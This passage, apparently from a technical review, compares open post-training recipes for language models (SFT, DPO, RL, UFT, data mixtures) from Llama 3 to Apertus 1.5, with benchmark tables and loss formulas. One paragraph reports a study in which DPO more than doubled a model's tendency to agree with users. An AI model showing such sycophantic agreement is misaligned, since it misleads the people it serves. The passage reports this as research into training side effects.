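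Two further controlled experiments varied the demonstrations and pairs. The first replaced the legal mixtures with equally large samples from Tülu 3, a general-purpose collection, and kept the models and training settings the same. General data had no consistent advantage. It caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning but less on rephrased questions, and it weakened refusals of unsafe requests but preserved more of the models' coverage. The second experiment removed the general examples from the legal mixture, and its results were similarly mixed. Developers therefore can't rely on adding general demonstrations to protect a model during specialised training.

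Controlled tests of merging and LoRA gave more consistent results. Settings that kept a model closer to the original made it forget less, but also learn less about law.

### Recipes from Llama 3 to Apertus 1.5

Llama 3 and Tülu 3, both from 2024, are the main precedents for the newer open recipes. Meta ran six rounds of SFT and DPO for Llama 3, with people comparing responses from different versions of the model. Tülu 3 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that a program can check. The table compares them with Olmo 3 and the models described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

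| Model | Order of stages | Source of the rejected responses | SFT term in the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT and DPO, six times | Recent versions of the model, with human judgements | Yes, with a weight of 0.2 |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RL | A pool of models, with scores from a judge model | No |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RL | Qwen3 0.6B, without a judgement | None described |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RL, DPO, charter training | The model itself, with scores from a judge model | None described |
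| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, RL, DPO in two rounds | A pool of 24 models, then the model itself, with scores from judge models | None described |

All five recipes use demonstrations and preferences in separate stages. Only the Llama 3 recipe adds an imitation term to the preference loss, and that term trains the model on the chosen responses rather than the original demonstrations.

Olmo 3 Think is the most useful case for judging whether a demonstration deserves a high score. Its developers had reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model. Further SFT on these traces made their model worse, so they paired each trace with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, following the delta learning idea that the contrast between responses matters more than the quality of either one. After this stage, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored higher on 14 of 17 benchmarks. UFT would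 have given the Qwen3 32B traces a score of 1 and kept raising their probability, much as the further SFT did.

The DPO stage did lower scores on two tests of instruction following. On one of them, IFEval, the larger model fell from 83.9 to 80.6 and the smaller one from 77.9 to 75.9. The larger model's drop is well above the usual variation between runs, which is about 0.9 points on IFEval. The preference stage therefore weakened a skill that SFT had taught, though much less than in the Mistral runs by Wang and colleagues at Salesforce. The RL stage then raised IFEval to 89.0 in the larger model and 88.2 in the smaller one.

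*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports another side effect in the conversational version of Olmo 3 7B. The model's tendency to agree with users more than doubled after DPO and persisted through RL. The preference data held 125,000 pairs labelled by the relative strength of the two models that wrote the responses, 125,000 labelled with the help of GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Training on the GPT-labelled pairs alone produced less of this agreement than training on the strength-based pairs alone. Pairs with an unjudged rejected response can therefore work well on reasoning benchmarks and still teach the model unintended behaviour.

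Apertus is a fully open model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. For the 70B model's first DPO round, Xu and colleagues had a judge model score responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. UNA and UFT are designed to fit scores of this kind, but Xu and colleagues kept only the best and worst responses to each prompt as a pair and discarded the scores. They cite an earlier comparison that favoured this rule over other ways of forming pairs. That comparison did not include fitting the scores directly, but pairs do avoid the problem of a score offset that varies between prompts.

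They also tested several ways to continue training from one SFT checkpoint of the 8B model. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of responses from other models, while online DPO uses fresh responses from the model being trained. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns and in several languages.

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
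| SFT, online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, RL, online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

None of these preference stages visibly harmed instruction following. Xu and colleagues attribute online DPO's advantage to training on the model's own responses. The two kinds of DPO may also have used different settings, as they did for the 70B model, where the judge, learning rate and β all changed.

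Developers sometimes use rewards to choose demonstrations. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from preliminary RL runs to the SFT data. This is nearly the reverse of UFT, since a measured reward determines which responses become demonstrations, and SFT then trains on them without using the reward.

### How developers choose a mixture

To choose their SFT mixture, the Olmo 3 developers trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time. Adding examples with precise instructions raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 and the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.9. Almost every dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mixture includes some of each. But as in the UFT sweep, each addition increased both the variety of examples and the amount of training.

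The same approach would have taken too much compute for the preference data because the reasoning traces were long. The developers instead compared sets of prompts using short answers, then generated reasoning traces for only the three best sets. They also varied the number of preference pairs, because stopping early turned out to be important. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues reused the prompts from one of Olmo 3's preference datasets, with new responses and labels.

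Olmo 3's data contain about 11 demonstrations for every preference pair, and Apertus's contain about 15, counting only its 3.7 million text conversations. The largest mixture in the UFT sweep had 13 demonstrations per rated response, and by the earlier estimate they supplied 96% of the net upward push. Training in separate stages keeps the demonstrations from dominating the preference data, because each stage has its own learning rate and stopping point, and the last stage uses only preference data. A single UFT run on the Olmo 3 or Apertus data would probably need to give the demonstrations much less weight.

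The Olmo 3 developers also used demonstrations before the SFT stage, mixing them into the text for a late phase of pretraining. With the total number of tokens fixed, including instructions and reasoning traces raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7.

### Adding an SFT term to DPO

Because DPO only compares the log-ratios of the two responses, training can reduce its loss while both become less likely. If the chosen response loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 30, the loss is the same as if the chosen response had gained 10 and the rejected one had lost 10. Adding an SFT term makes the first outcome more costly. The usual form is

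DPO loss − (α/n) log π(y_w | x),

where n is the number of tokens in the chosen response y_w and α sets the strength of the imitation. Meta used α = 0.2 for Llama 3, partly to stop the probability of chosen responses from falling.

At β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with a strength of 0.05. For a 200-token response, the SFT term adds 0.2/200, or 0.001. DPO's push weakens as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows, and falls to 0.001 when the gap has widened by about 46 nats. Beyond that point, the SFT term pushes the chosen response up more strongly than DPO does.

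Using the SFT term involves a different assumption about the response than giving a demonstration a score of 1. The SFT term applies to a response that has already won a comparison, and that response doesn't have to be as good as the best responses to other prompts. A demonstration in UFT has won no comparison. A developer can raise or lower α without changing any label, whereas lowering a demonstration's score in UFT changes both the strength of the push and the point where it stops. The SFT term's push on the log-probability stays constant, while UFT's fades.

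An SFT term can still do harm if the chosen response is better than the rejected one but worse than what the model already writes. This seems to be the case for the Qwen3 32B traces in Olmo 3. Adding an SFT loss on separate demonstrations to the preference loss, as Fernando and colleagues did in their controlled tests of joint training, carries a similar risk.

CapTrack's DPO training may also have included an SFT term. The paper gives the plain DPO formula, but its list of settings includes "RPO α", a common name for the weight of that term, with a value of 0.2. If Thede and colleagues used it, their DPO model was also trained to imitate the chosen responses, and it still forgot little. Imitation itself would then be a less likely cause of the heavy forgetting under SFT than the quality of the demonstrations or the much greater weight on imitation.

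### Why the stages stay separate

Several capable teams keep the stages apart, which shows that separation works at scale and that a preference stage after SFT needn't ruin a model. This is much weaker evidence that joint training would be worse, because the comparisons that the Olmo 3 and Apertus developers describe are between datasets, orders and kinds of preference training, rather than between joint and separate training. The two teams also disagree on order, with DPO before RL in Olmo 3 and after it in Apertus.

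Saving compute is one reason to keep the stages separate, even if a joint run would give a better model. Olmo 3's SFT stage trains on 2.27 million demonstrations twice, and its DPO stage trains on 200,000 pairs once, which is less than a tenth as many responses. A developer with a finished SFT model can therefore try several sets of pairs with fairly little compute, whereas joint training would require repeating the whole run for every new mixture.

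Some preference data also don't exist when training starts. Online DPO needs responses from a model that can already answer, and a freshly pretrained model would mostly produce poor ones for the judge to compare. A joint run could add such data later, but it would then start to resemble two-stage training again.

Habit probably matters as well. Olmo 3 reuses prompts from Tülu 3. Apertus reuses prompts from Olmo 3 and trains with a length-normalised version of DPO that Tülu 3 had used. The use of separate stages in these recipes is better understood as one inherited choice than as three independent decisions.

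One bad run can also make an alternative look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues dropped the final charter stage, which trains the model on a published set of principles, from Apertus 70B because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they found that inconsistent tokenizer settings between two runs had caused the damage. Once they corrected the settings, training was stable and the stage made the model slightly better at following the charter. A similar fault could explain the failed joint runs at Fudan.

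The Olmo 3 data are public, so other researchers could run the missing comparison by training the 7-billion-parameter base model on the same demonstrations and pairs, once in separate stages and once jointly, with equal effort put into tuning each. A third run could score every demonstration 1, but it would require ratings for the paired responses, which a judge model could supply.
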